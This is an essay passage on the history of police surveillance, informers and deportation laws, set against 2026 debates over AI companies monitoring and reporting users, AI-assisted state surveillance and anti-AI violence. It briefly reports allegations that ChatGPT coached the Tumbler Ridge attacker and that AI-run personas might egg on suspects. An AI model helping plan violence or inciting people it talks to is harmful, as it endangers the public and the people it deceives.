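### Why fingerprints won

Bertillon's measurements depended on the skill of the person taking them. Two officers could get different results from the same prisoner, and a small error could send a clerk to the wrong drawer. The system also worked badly for people who were still growing. Fingerprinting required only ink and a card, and fingerprints stayed the same for life.

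Police could not use fingerprints on a large scale until they had a way to file them. In the 1890s Edward Henry, a British police chief in Bengal, and his Indian colleagues Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose devised a filing system. A clerk first noted which of the ten fingers had a whorl, a pattern of circles or spirals. Each finger either had one or did not, which gave 2^10, or 1,024, groups. Scotland Yard adopted the system in 1901.

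Unlike body measurements, fingerprints can also link a suspect to a crime scene. Vincenzo Peruggia left a thumbprint on the glass when he stole the *Mona Lisa* from the Louvre in 1911. The Paris police had taken his prints after an earlier arrest, but they filed their cards by body measurement and could not search them by fingerprint. Italian police arrested him two years later, after he tried to sell the painting to a dealer in Florence. France nevertheless kept Bertillonage until the 1930s, according to Jensen.

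All these methods let police identify a man only if they already had a record of him, so they relied on informers to learn that a stranger was planning an attack.

### Plots that police stopped

Italy has some of the best evidence that intelligence work prevented attacks. In early June 1906 police found several bombs in the shop of an anarchist barber in Ancona. Two weeks later they found three more near the railway line the king was due to take into the city. In 1911, with help from Italian consuls in Geneva and New York, police arrested three anarchists in Genoa and Turin who apparently meant to attack the king at an exhibition. Two had arrived from New York with weapons, explosives and publications praising Bresci.

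In the 1890s, the Italian police never found the people who bombed the parliament and two ministries. Jensen thinks better intelligence probably deserves some credit for the near disappearance of anarchist terrorism in Italy between 1900 and the First World War. But he also notes that Italian agents provocateurs were partly responsible for some of the plots that police foiled.

Police sometimes let a plot develop to collect evidence. In August 1896 Robert Anderson, the head of London's detectives, learned that two Irish-American Fenians had left New York for Europe. Securing Europe's *Informal European Security* recounts that he let the conspirators make dynamite in Antwerp and disperse before he acted. On 13 September he telegraphed the police in Glasgow, Rotterdam and Boulogne, who made the arrests without difficulty. The attacks never took place, but no government would extradite the suspects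 or share the evidence, and those held in France and the Netherlands returned to New York.

### Plots that police helped to create

Delaying arrests gives police better evidence, but it also gives an informer time to encourage the plot. In January 1892 British police arrested a group of anarchists over a plan to make bombs in Walsall, a town in the English Midlands. The men believed the bombs were for Russia. Auguste Coulon, who had encouraged the scheme, was a paid informer of William Melville, a Special Branch inspector. Melville refused to say in court whether he had paid Coulon, but research in police files has since confirmed Coulon's role. Three men were sentenced to ten years in prison and a fourth to five years under the Explosive Substances Act.

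In 1890, an agent of Russia's Paris office who called himself Landesen drew Russian exiles into a bomb plot and let the French police arrest them. A French court sentenced him to five years in his absence. He later headed the office under another name until a Russian journalist exposed him in 1909.

Officers and informers who gained from exposing bomb plots had a reason to create them. In 1903 a captain of the Spanish civil guard organised a bomb conspiracy in Tarragona so that he could impress his superiors by foiling it. Joan Rull, a former anarchist in Barcelona, became an informer for money and won the governor's confidence. In July 1907 police arrested him for planting the bombs he was supposed to help them find, and Spain later executed him.

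Dropping or exposing an informer could also be dangerous. In London, the Italian police officer Ettore Prina recruited an anarchist named Gennaro Rubino, who lost the job after his comrades found out. In 1902 Rubino travelled to Brussels and fired three shots at King Leopold II but missed. He apparently hoped to prove his loyalty to the movement. He had bought the revolver and paid for the journey with money from Prina.

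According to Jensen, Dmitrii Bogrov's former anarchist comrades discovered that he worked for the police and threatened to kill him unless he murdered a high official. In September 1911 he shot Prime Minister Stolypin at the Kiev opera, which he had entered with a ticket that the police had given him.

These cases make it hard to judge how well informers worked. The Walsall arrests looked like a success at the time, and the Tarragona plot would have too if the captain's scheme had worked. A count of foiled plots is therefore weak evidence that informers were effective, unless someone outside the police can check who started the plots.

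### Hoover's card index

The United States had no federal detective force for political cases when Czolgosz shot McKinley in 1901. The Justice Department created its Bureau of Investigation in 1908. After the bombings of June 1919, one of which damaged the home of Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer, the department set up a division to study radicals. Palmer chose J. Edgar Hoover, a 24-year-old lawyer, to run it.

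Hoover had worked at the Library of Congress while he was a student, and he organised information about radicals much as a library catalogues its books. His staff made cards for people, organisations, publications and places, with references to the relevant files. An official could look up a town to find its radical groups, then their newspapers and members. By late 1921 the index had about 450,000 cards.

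*How the invention of dynamite, anarchists, library science, and J. Edgar Hoover* (2024), a note on the library blog Stephen's Lighthouse about Steven Johnson's book *The Infernal Machine*, says the four things in its title together spurred the creation of the modern surveillance state. This account fits the United States better than Europe, where Russia and Italy already had large surveillance systems.

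The index helped officials choose whom to arrest in the Palmer raids of 1919 and 1920, but no court convicted anyone of the June 1919 attacks or the Wall Street bombing. Investigators came closest to solving the bombings through ordinary detective work, by tracing leaflets left at the June bomb sites to a print shop in Brooklyn.

In 1924 a new attorney general, Harlan Fiske Stone, closed the division, limited the Bureau to investigating violations of federal law, and made Hoover its director. Congress had not written Stone's limits into law, so they depended on the attorney general and the president of the day. Political surveillance returned in the 1930s at President Franklin Roosevelt's request. Hoover ran the Bureau, later renamed the FBI, until he died in 1972.

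### When a chatbot company calls the police

AI companies can monitor what their users ask without relying on informers. In August 2025 OpenAI said it used automated systems to find ChatGPT users who seemed to be planning to harm others. A small team of human reviewers read their conversations and could ban their accounts. If the team saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, it could inform the police. OpenAI said it was not reporting users who might harm themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

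In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over violent content. Employees had discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for reporting. After the shooting it loosened its criteria and said that it would have reported the account under the new ones.

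Nobody can know whether a report would have saved lives. Canadian police had visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. But a report about violent conversations might have led them to look again.

The provincial government announced in July that it was pursuing legal action against OpenAI (Weichel, *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says*, 2026). The dispute widened in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, then asked the federal government to make AI companies accountable under criminal law (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Helping to plan an attack is much worse than failing to report one, and the two accusations call for different laws.

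The federal government had already introduced Bill C-34 in June, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce harmful content and have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety group, says that the bill's effect will depend on how the details are worked out. Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) notes that he may have meant only the existing bill.

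A lawsuit in California also argues that OpenAI should have alerted police to warning signs in a user's conversations, according to NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026). A partial precedent for such a duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the state's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But unlike a therapist, who has met the patient and can ask what he meant, an AI company usually has only text from a stranger.

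A low threshold for reporting would catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it would also send police to the homes of novelists, teenagers making jokes and people describing violent thoughts because they want help. Some of those seeking help would stop asking for it, and a careful attacker could switch to an open-weight model, which has no provider to report him.

### A billion users and a thousand attackers

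The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare attackers are. Suppose that a chatbot has one billion users and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would raise 990 true alarms and 999,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

Let p be the share of users planning an attack, s the share of planners the detector catches, and f the share of other users it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). When p is one in a million, false alarms far outnumber true ones even when f is very small.

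*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes the same argument about governments that use AI to search for dissidents. It concludes that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This conclusion is too strong, because a better detector can have a lower false-alarm rate, and a company can check the alarms again before it acts. The table adds two further checks to the illustration, again with invented error rates.

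| Stage | Planners still flagged | Other users still flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector applied to all users | 990 | 999,999 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Second check, which keeps 95% of planners and 1% of others | About 941 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Third check, which keeps 90% of planners and 1% of others | About 846 | About 100 | About 9 in 10 |

The extra checks make the final list far more accurate, but they miss another 144 planners. They work this well only if each one uses new evidence. If two programs read the same text, both may wrongly flag a novelist's murder scene. A reviewer who can see the whole conversation, or ask the user a question, is more likely to notice the mistake.

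A large company could check a million alarms. At ten minutes each, this would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 80 people working full time for a year. Strangers would then be reading a million private conversations, almost all of them innocent. A police force that received all the alarms would have the harder job of finding and visiting people.

A narrower search also helps. Suppose police use other evidence to narrow the search to 10,000 users, 100 of whom are planning attacks. The same detector would raise 99 true alarms and about 10 false ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian likewise think AI is much better at confirming a known suspect's identity than at finding unknown suspects among millions. Political police in the 1900s also did better when they started from a tip.

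### Protecting innocent users

Companies can design monitoring so that it reveals less about innocent people. Software can make the first two checks, so that a person reads only the conversations that both flag. Companies can withhold the user's name and address from that reviewer until a second reviewer agrees the threat is serious. They can also delete false alarms quickly and publish how many users they report and how often they are wrong. A law could require a court order before police search the stored conversations for anything else.

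Some designs hide individual users altogether. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations without identifying details and group similar ones. Analysts see only these groups, which can help them notice that many accounts are running the same fraud. The system discards groups that are too small, which helps protect users' privacy but means it would probably miss a lone attacker.

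In 2021 Apple proposed comparing photos that people uploaded from their phones with a list of known images of child abuse. To protect privacy, the system would have used encryption to prevent Apple from examining the matches until an account had about 30. Critics objected that a government could order Apple to add political images to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. The method would also work poorly on conversations, because an attacker's words do not usually match a known text.

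### What AI adds to state surveillance

Governments have long been short of people to read reports, follow suspects and search files. Hoover's staff had to make and sort every card by hand. Language was also an obstacle, as it was for a police chief in Paterson who spoke no Italian. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) points out that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. A model can translate an intercepted conversation, summarise it and connect it to other records in seconds.

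Sania and colleagues compare six AI systems in democracies and autocracies, including number-plate readers in the United States, police vans with live facial recognition in Britain, and systems used for policing in China and Russia. They find similar problems under both kinds of government. Agencies combine records from different sources for police use, the rules do not deter misuse, and staff often ignore the procedures meant to keep a human in control. The British vans come close to Viguié's universal eye without requiring officers to take sixty hours of lessons in describing ears.

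A system built for one purpose can easily be used for another. During the Covid-19 pandemic, China gave people coloured health codes that determined whether they could travel. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. They also describe how local officials exaggerate signs of danger when their superiors demand vigilance, and the Tarragona captain had the same motive.

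AI could also do some of the work of informers. By 2025 a county in Arizona was paying for AI-run personas that talk to suspected criminals online, and the company selling them had advertised personas for approaching political protesters. One officer could run hundreds of such conversations. A persona designed to keep a suspect talking might encourage him, as Coulon did, but unlike Coulon it would leave a full transcript for a court to examine.

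### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether an AI company could refuse to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already in use on classified American networks under contracts that did not cover such surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to "any lawful use" of the model.

Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In his view, this was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

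President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The administration accused Anthropic of endangering national security by placing its own limits on the armed forces. One can reasonably argue that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor but objected to the threats against his company.

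OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. A 2 March update to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the department may not use OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. But the contract describes the forbidden surveillance as "intentional" and "deliberate", and Tech Policy Press warns that these words could greatly weaken the protection when the government collects Americans' data incidentally. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) also say that the contract relies partly on Pentagon policies, which the department could change.

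Anthropic sued, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its models, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, Guariglia welcomed the ruling in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), but noted that it did not settle whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

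On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

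Neither ruling decided whether the government may use AI to assemble purchased data about Americans. A contract can limit only one supplier, and an agency that dislikes its terms can look for another, whereas a law would apply to all suppliers. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

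## Deportation, detention and the widening of targets

Governments often used powers meant for bombers against people who had committed no violence. This usually began with a law that did not clearly define whom it covered. Officials decided that themselves, often without a trial, and the courts had little power to correct them. Governments widened their targets most when they stood to gain from reading the law broadly, for instance by weakening an opposition party or breaking a strike.

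### Bismarck and Crispi

Germany's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, used two shootings to justify suppressing a legal party. On 11 May 1878 Max Hödel, a young tinsmith, fired at Emperor Wilhelm I in Berlin and missed. Hödel had anarchist contacts, and the Social Democrats had expelled him. Bismarck still sent the Reichstag a bill against the Social Democrats, which it rejected by 251 votes to 57. On 2 June Karl Nobiling seriously wounded the emperor with a shotgun. Investigators never tied the party to that attack either, but Bismarck dissolved the Reichstag and campaigned on the socialist danger, and the new Reichstag passed his law in October.

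The law let police ban any association, meeting or publication that used socialist agitation to try to overthrow the existing order. Appeals went to a special commission instead of the ordinary courts. In Berlin, Hamburg and some other cities, police could also expel people they considered dangerous, and expelled several hundred. Bismarck defended the law by arguing that socialist agitation had prepared the ground for murder. The socialist party's programme had promised to use only legal means, but the party deleted the word "legal" in 1880, when few legal means were left. Its candidates could still stand for the Reichstag, and their share of the vote rose from about 9% in 1877 to nearly 20% in 1890, the year the law lapsed.

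An anarchist shot at Francesco Crispi, Italy's prime minister, in June 1894, eight days before Caserio killed President Carnot of France. In July the Italian parliament passed three laws on explosives, incitement and public security. The government presented them as measures against anarchists, but the third also banned associations that aimed to overthrow the social order by violence. In October Crispi used it to dissolve the Italian Socialist Party, which took part in elections and had broken with the anarchists two years earlier. The party survived and won more seats in the 1895 election.

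### Confinement without conviction

The July laws also extended *domicilio coatto*, or forced residence, which let officials send people to live under guard, usually on a small island. Italy had used it since the 1860s, at first against brigands in the south. Under the 1894 law, a provincial panel that included a judge, a prosecutor and a government official could confine someone who had shown a deliberate intention to commit violence against the social order. The panel did not have to find that he had committed a crime, and it relied heavily on what the police said about him.

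Officials defended the system as a way to deal with dangerous men whom witnesses were too frightened to testify against. It was milder than prison in some respects, since detainees could walk around the island by day and received a small allowance. But a man could still be sent to Lipari or Ustica after he had served his sentence, or after a jury had acquitted him.

The special law expired at the end of 1895, but the ordinary police law still allowed forced residence. Malatesta, who had by then publicly renounced propaganda by the deed, was sent to the islands in 1898 after serving a prison sentence over bread riots in Ancona. He escaped by boat the next year. Galleani, whose followers probably carried out the bombings of 1919, escaped from Pantelleria in 1900 and reached the United States in 1901. Mussolini's government adapted forced residence in 1926 and sent communists, socialists and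 liberals to some of the same islands.

### Montjuïc and Spain's expulsions

After the Corpus Christi bombing of June 1896, Barcelona's police arrested about 400 people and held many of them in Montjuïc castle. Besides anarchists, the prisoners included union members, republicans and teachers at non-religious schools. Guards kept some of them awake for days, fed them salt cod without water, beat them and burned them until they confessed. A law of September 1896 increased the penalties for bombings and allowed the government to close anarchist associations.

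A military court tried 87 prisoners behind closed doors. After a higher military court reviewed the sentences, soldiers shot five men in May 1897. About twenty others went to prison. The courts acquitted most of the rest, but the government expelled many of them anyway. Historians still do not know who threw the bomb, and some suspect a French anarchist who escaped.

The torture became known abroad largely because of Fernando Tarrida del Mármol, an engineer and anarchist whom the authorities had held in the castle and released. He published accounts of it in Paris, and campaigners held protest meetings in several countries. In 1900 the Spanish government released the remaining convicts.

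Jensen describes how Spain removed scores of anarchists, often destitute, from its prisons and expelled them across its borders or put them on leaky ships to England. The receiving governments resented this and had little idea which arrivals were dangerous, since Spain had expelled people who had been acquitted as well as suspects.

Barcelona's authorities tortured prisoners again in 1909. A general strike against sending conscripts to Morocco had turned into five days of street fighting, and the police and army killed at least 200 people while suppressing it. The authorities then executed five prisoners. One was Francisco Ferrer, an anarchist educator known across Europe, whom a military court convicted on very weak evidence of leading the rising.

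### Argentina's two laws

Argentina passed its first expulsion law before it had a serious problem with anarchist bombs. Its workforce was full of Italian and Spanish immigrants, and a wave of strikes in November 1902 threatened the export harvest. Within days, Congress passed the Residence Law, which allowed the government to expel, without involving a judge, any foreigner whose conduct endangered national security or disturbed public order. Those expelled had three days to leave. Since a strike could easily count as disturbing public order, the government used the law to expel union organisers.

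Anarchist terrorism in Argentina occurred mainly in 1909 and 1910. In November 1909 a young anarchist killed the police chief of Buenos Aires, whose men had shot demonstrators on May Day. In June 1910 a bomb exploded in the Teatro Colón, the city's opera house. Two days later Congress passed the Social Defence Law, which barred anarchists from entering the country, banned their associations and allowed the death penalty for fatal bombings. According to Jensen, Argentina also sent agents to the main European ports to look for dangerous anarchists among departing emigrants.

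The government could cite a real attack to justify the 1910 law, but the broader 1902 law lasted longer, until Argentina repealed it in 1958.

### American immigration law

The United States began with a narrower law, the Immigration Act of March 1903, which barred anarchists and anyone who advocated the violent overthrow of government or the assassination of officials. A separate section covered people who merely opposed all organised government, and officials could deport them within three years of arrival. Congress was responding to the murder of President McKinley, but the act would not have applied to his assassin, Leon Czolgosz, who was born in Michigan.

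John Turner, an English trade unionist, became the test case. Immigration officers arrested him in October 1903 after he lectured in New York, and held him on Ellis Island for several months. Turner said he was an anarchist, but the government had no evidence that he had planned or encouraged any violence. His lawyer, Clarence Darrow, argued that the law should not cover a philosophical anarchist, who merely hoped people would one day live without government.

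The Supreme Court ruled against Turner in *Turner v. Williams* (1904). It held that Congress could exclude even philosophical anarchists if it thought spreading their ideas was dangerous. It also held that a foreigner Congress had barred from the country could not claim the constitutional rights of those who belonged there. The court treated deportation as an administrative measure, not a punishment, so Turner had no right to a jury.

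An act of February 1907 restated the rules on anarchists. Officials seldom used them, turning away only a few dozen people as anarchists in nearly two decades. In 1917 Congress abolished the time limit for deporting people who advocated anarchism or revolution, and the Immigration Act of October 1918 made belonging to an organisation that advocated violent revolution sufficient grounds for deportation. The government could now deport a foreign member of such an organisation who had lived in the country for thirty years, even if he had never advocated violent revolution himself.

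The government used the 1918 act against some of the people Congress had in mind. On 24 June 1919, three weeks after the bombings in seven cities, it deported Galleani and eight of his followers. But it had no proof that they had planted the bombs, and others in the group remained in the country.

### The Palmer raids

The Justice Department, which had set up Hoover's division to find the bombers, soon turned to much larger organisations. On 7 November 1919 its agents raided the Union of Russian Workers in about a dozen cities. The union's constitution called for revolution, but many immigrants had joined for its English classes and social events. In New York, agents and police beat people with clubs and detained about 200, then released most of them because they had no connection with the union. On 21 December an army transport, the *Buford*, left for Russia with 249 deportees. The best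 known was Emma Goldman, and most of the others belonged to the union.

On 2 January 1920 agents raided the two new communist parties in more than thirty cities. The Bureau of Investigation had told its informers to arrange party meetings for that evening, so that members would be easy to find. The Labor Department, which controlled deportation, had signed about 3,000 warrants, but agents also arrested many people without one. Estimates of total arrests range from 3,000 to 10,000, partly because nobody kept proper records of people the police released after a few hours or days.

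In Detroit, agents held about 800 people for up to six days in a federal building corridor with one toilet. A few days before the raids, the Labor Department had changed its rules so that inspectors could question a prisoner before telling him he could have a lawyer. Many prisoners admitted belonging to a party without understanding that this was enough for the government to deport them.

The agents were looking for communists, and so missed the probable bombers, Galleani's followers, who belonged to no party.

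### Louis Post's review

Only the secretary of labor could order a deportation. In March 1920, with the secretary ill and another senior official leaving to run for the Senate, the job fell to the assistant secretary, Louis F. Post, a 70-year-old lawyer and former magazine editor. Post read the files himself. He disregarded evidence that agents had seized illegally and confessions that inspectors had obtained before the prisoner could see a lawyer. He also required proof that a member had knowingly joined. The Communist Party had absorbed whole branches of the Socialist Party, so some men were on its lists without having asked to be.

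By the middle of April, Post had decided about 1,600 cases and cancelled 1,141 of the warrants, or 71%. He also reduced bail, which had often been $10,000, far more than a labourer could pay. In May the secretary, William B. Wilson, ruled that membership of the smaller Communist Labor Party was not a ground for deportation. The government eventually deported roughly 600 of those it had arrested in January.

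Members of Congress tried to impeach Post. In May he defended himself before a House committee, testifying that the raids on supposedly violent revolutionaries had found three pistols. The committee dropped the matter.

A few judges ruled in favor of detainees. In February 1920 a federal judge in Montana freed a man because officials had seized the evidence against him illegally. In June, in *Colyer v. Skeffington*, Judge George Anderson of Boston ordered the release of a group of people arrested in the January raids. He condemned the arrests without warrants and wrote that "a mob is a mob" even when it consists of government officials. But he reviewed only about twenty cases, and in 1922 an appeals court reversed part of his decision because it thought the Communist Party did advocate force.

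Post stopped far more deportations than the judges did. The law gave him the same wide discretion that his colleague had used to sign 3,000 warrants, and another official could have approved nearly all the deportations. The prisoners were protected mainly because the department that arrested them needed another department's consent to deport them.

### Palmer's defence

Attorney General Palmer had survived a bomb at his front door, and the Senate had passed a resolution in October 1919 demanding to know why he had not done more. He told the House committee in June 1920 that he had enforced the law as Congress wrote it. Congress had made membership the test for deportation, so he did not need to show that each member was violent. Secretary Wilson had ruled in January that members of the Communist Party were deportable. Palmer accused Post of following his own sympathy for radicals instead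 of the statute.

Palmer was largely right about the statute, which did not require an act of violence, and *Turner* suggested that the courts would accept that. His argument was much weaker on the arrests without warrants, the beatings and the delayed access to lawyers, which no statute authorised. Twelve prominent lawyers, including the future Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter, documented these abuses in a report that May.

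Palmer also stood to gain politically, since he was seeking the Democratic nomination for president. His department warned of a revolutionary uprising on May Day 1920. New York put its whole police force on duty, but no uprising occurred. Palmer lost the nomination that summer. The thousands of arrests did not prevent the Wall Street bombing that September.

In 1990, Congress repealed most of the rules that allowed deportation for political beliefs, but someone who teaches opposition to all organised government still cannot become an American citizen.

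### Attacks over AI in 2026

Attacks on people connected with AI have again led officials to look for a wider threat. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers", according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*.

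Four days later, prosecutors allege, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, where security staff said he threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police said he was carrying incendiary devices, kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning". Local News Matters (2026) reports that the document allegedly called for killing AI executives and investors and listed what purported to be their names and addresses.

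The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges*, 2026). California charged the defendant with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard. These charges concern specific violent acts and do not depend on his views about AI.

U.S. attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026). Hoodline (2026) reports more cautiously that terrorism charges would depend on what investigators found. Federal law defines domestic terrorism as dangerous crimes that appear intended to intimidate civilians or coerce a government, but has no separate offence of that name. The label can still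 affect the FBI's investigation and the length of the sentence.

Other incidents in 2026 ranged from serious plots to disruptive protest. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), by the Soufan Center, a New York security research group, mentions a foiled plot to kill senior officials at a White House event in June. The motives included anger about data centres' use of water. A township treasurer in Michigan resigned after death threats. In the Netherlands, members of Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data centre.

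The Soufan Center also followed a year of posts about data centres, mainly on X and Reddit. It found hundreds with threatening language, a small fraction of all the posts opposing data centres. Most direct threats of violence concerned buildings and equipment, not people, and many of the others looked like angry rhetoric. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their area. Opponents have also succeeded by legal means, including a statewide moratorium in New York on the largest data centres.

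### "Anti-technology extremists"

In May 2026 *WIRED* reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, the offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. The documents describe a threat from "anti-technology extremists", according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. Gizmodo says the people mentioned under this heading range from a group linked to murders to residents at town hall meetings.

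Some of the warnings are reasonable. A fusion centre in Pennsylvania warned that criminals, extremists and foreign states might attack data centres, and the Indianapolis shooting shows that local officials are also at risk. Other warnings do not clearly separate protest from violence. A New York police intelligence bureau, quoted in SOFX's *FBI DHS Track Anti Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows*, predicted that AI could "fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" and extremist violence. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reports that a bulletin in Virginia warned of "pre-operational planning" around technology sites, which could look much the same as a resident photographing a site before a planning hearing.

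Computing also mentions reports that police arrested people protesting at public meetings about data centres in several states, including California and New Jersey. An arrest for disrupting a meeting is not a terrorism case, and these accounts do not show that the intelligence reports led to the arrests. The documents are evidence that agencies are watching a very broad group, but not that the government has prosecuted peaceful opponents of AI as terrorists.

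Researchers who take the danger seriously have reasons beyond the two April attacks. Veilleux-Lepage's *Beyond Misuse* (2026) argues that AI is creating conditions, such as labour-market upheaval, that have historically preceded political violence. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study of American adults that found an association between fear of technology and support for political violence. But many more people say violence is sometimes justified than ever commit any, so such a survey is a poor guide to whom police should watch.

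Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Mauro Lubrano, two of the main scholars of anti-technology extremism, warn against treating organised opposition to AI, or support for regulating it, as extremism (Combs 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). The Soufan Center noted in May that many groups critical of AI publicly rejected violence after the attack on Altman's home. Russell Lundberg, a security scholar, argues in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* that organisations usually restrain violence at first, because they give angry people something else to do. He cites New York's taxi and rideshare drivers, whose union got the state to withdraw a proposal for robotaxis.

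### The 2025 memorandum

The federal government had widened its approach to domestic terrorism before the attacks over AI. President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 in September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum directs the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate organised political violence, including the people who fund it, and does not mention AI.

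The memorandum lists anti-American, anti-Christian and anti-capitalist views as "common threads" behind violent conduct, but does not make holding them an offence. It is narrower than *WIRED*'s description, reproduced in IFP's *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows* (2026), of an order to target anyone with such beliefs. Still, it gives investigators a list of opinions to look for, and they could mistake many peaceful critics of large technology companies for anti-capitalists.

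The administration argues that political violence has become more organised, and that police should find the networks behind it before the next murder. In July 2026, on Techdirt's *domestic terrorism* page, Melinda Haas called the memorandum the legal engine behind a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters, and pointed out that Congress never approved it. That month the State Department invited more than 65 countries to a meeting on left-wing terrorism, where Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused Iran and Cuba of helping to fund the movement but offered no evidence.

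American citizens who oppose AI have much stronger protection than the foreigners whom Palmer arrested. A presidential memorandum cannot create a crime, *Brandenburg* protects advocacy that falls short of incitement, and prosecutors still have to prove an ordinary offence to a jury. But no jury reviews a decision to open a file on someone, and most people never learn that a file on them exists.

### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

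AI companies also watch for threats to their staff. In September 2026 the journalist Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. "Pre-crime" was his own term for the approach, though an Anthropic security manager had spoken on a podcast about "predictive and preventative" work.

Boguslaw's evidence comes from the podcast, a job advertisement and earlier news reports. In the podcast, another Anthropic manager said a contractor's alert about a protest had given the company an hour to move an executive to a different entrance. The advertisement was for an analyst to track threats including "terrorism, crime, activism". Anthropic had told *The Wall Street Journal* in July that it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and it has reported threats to police.

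In one case, Anthropic reported to San Francisco police that a man had told Claude he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The man told a newspaper that he had been joking. Anthropic cited an internal policy and refused to show police the messages. This partly protected the user's privacy but left the police unable to judge for themselves how serious the threat was.

These facts show that Anthropic tracks protests near its staff and keeps records on some individuals, but not that it has reported anyone to police for peaceful activism. After the attack on Altman's home, any AI company would have good reason to protect its executives, and driving around a protest does the protesters no harm. Listing activism alongside terrorism as a threat is harder to defend. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw, but *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026) reports that it rejects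 the allegations.

A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* fears that AI companies will report too many people as public hostility towards the companies grows. Companies lose little by reporting a harmless person but may face lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge if they fail to report an attacker. They also decide who counts as a person of interest without needing an outside official's approval, whereas the Labor Department had to approve Palmer's deportations.

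## International agreements and police cooperation

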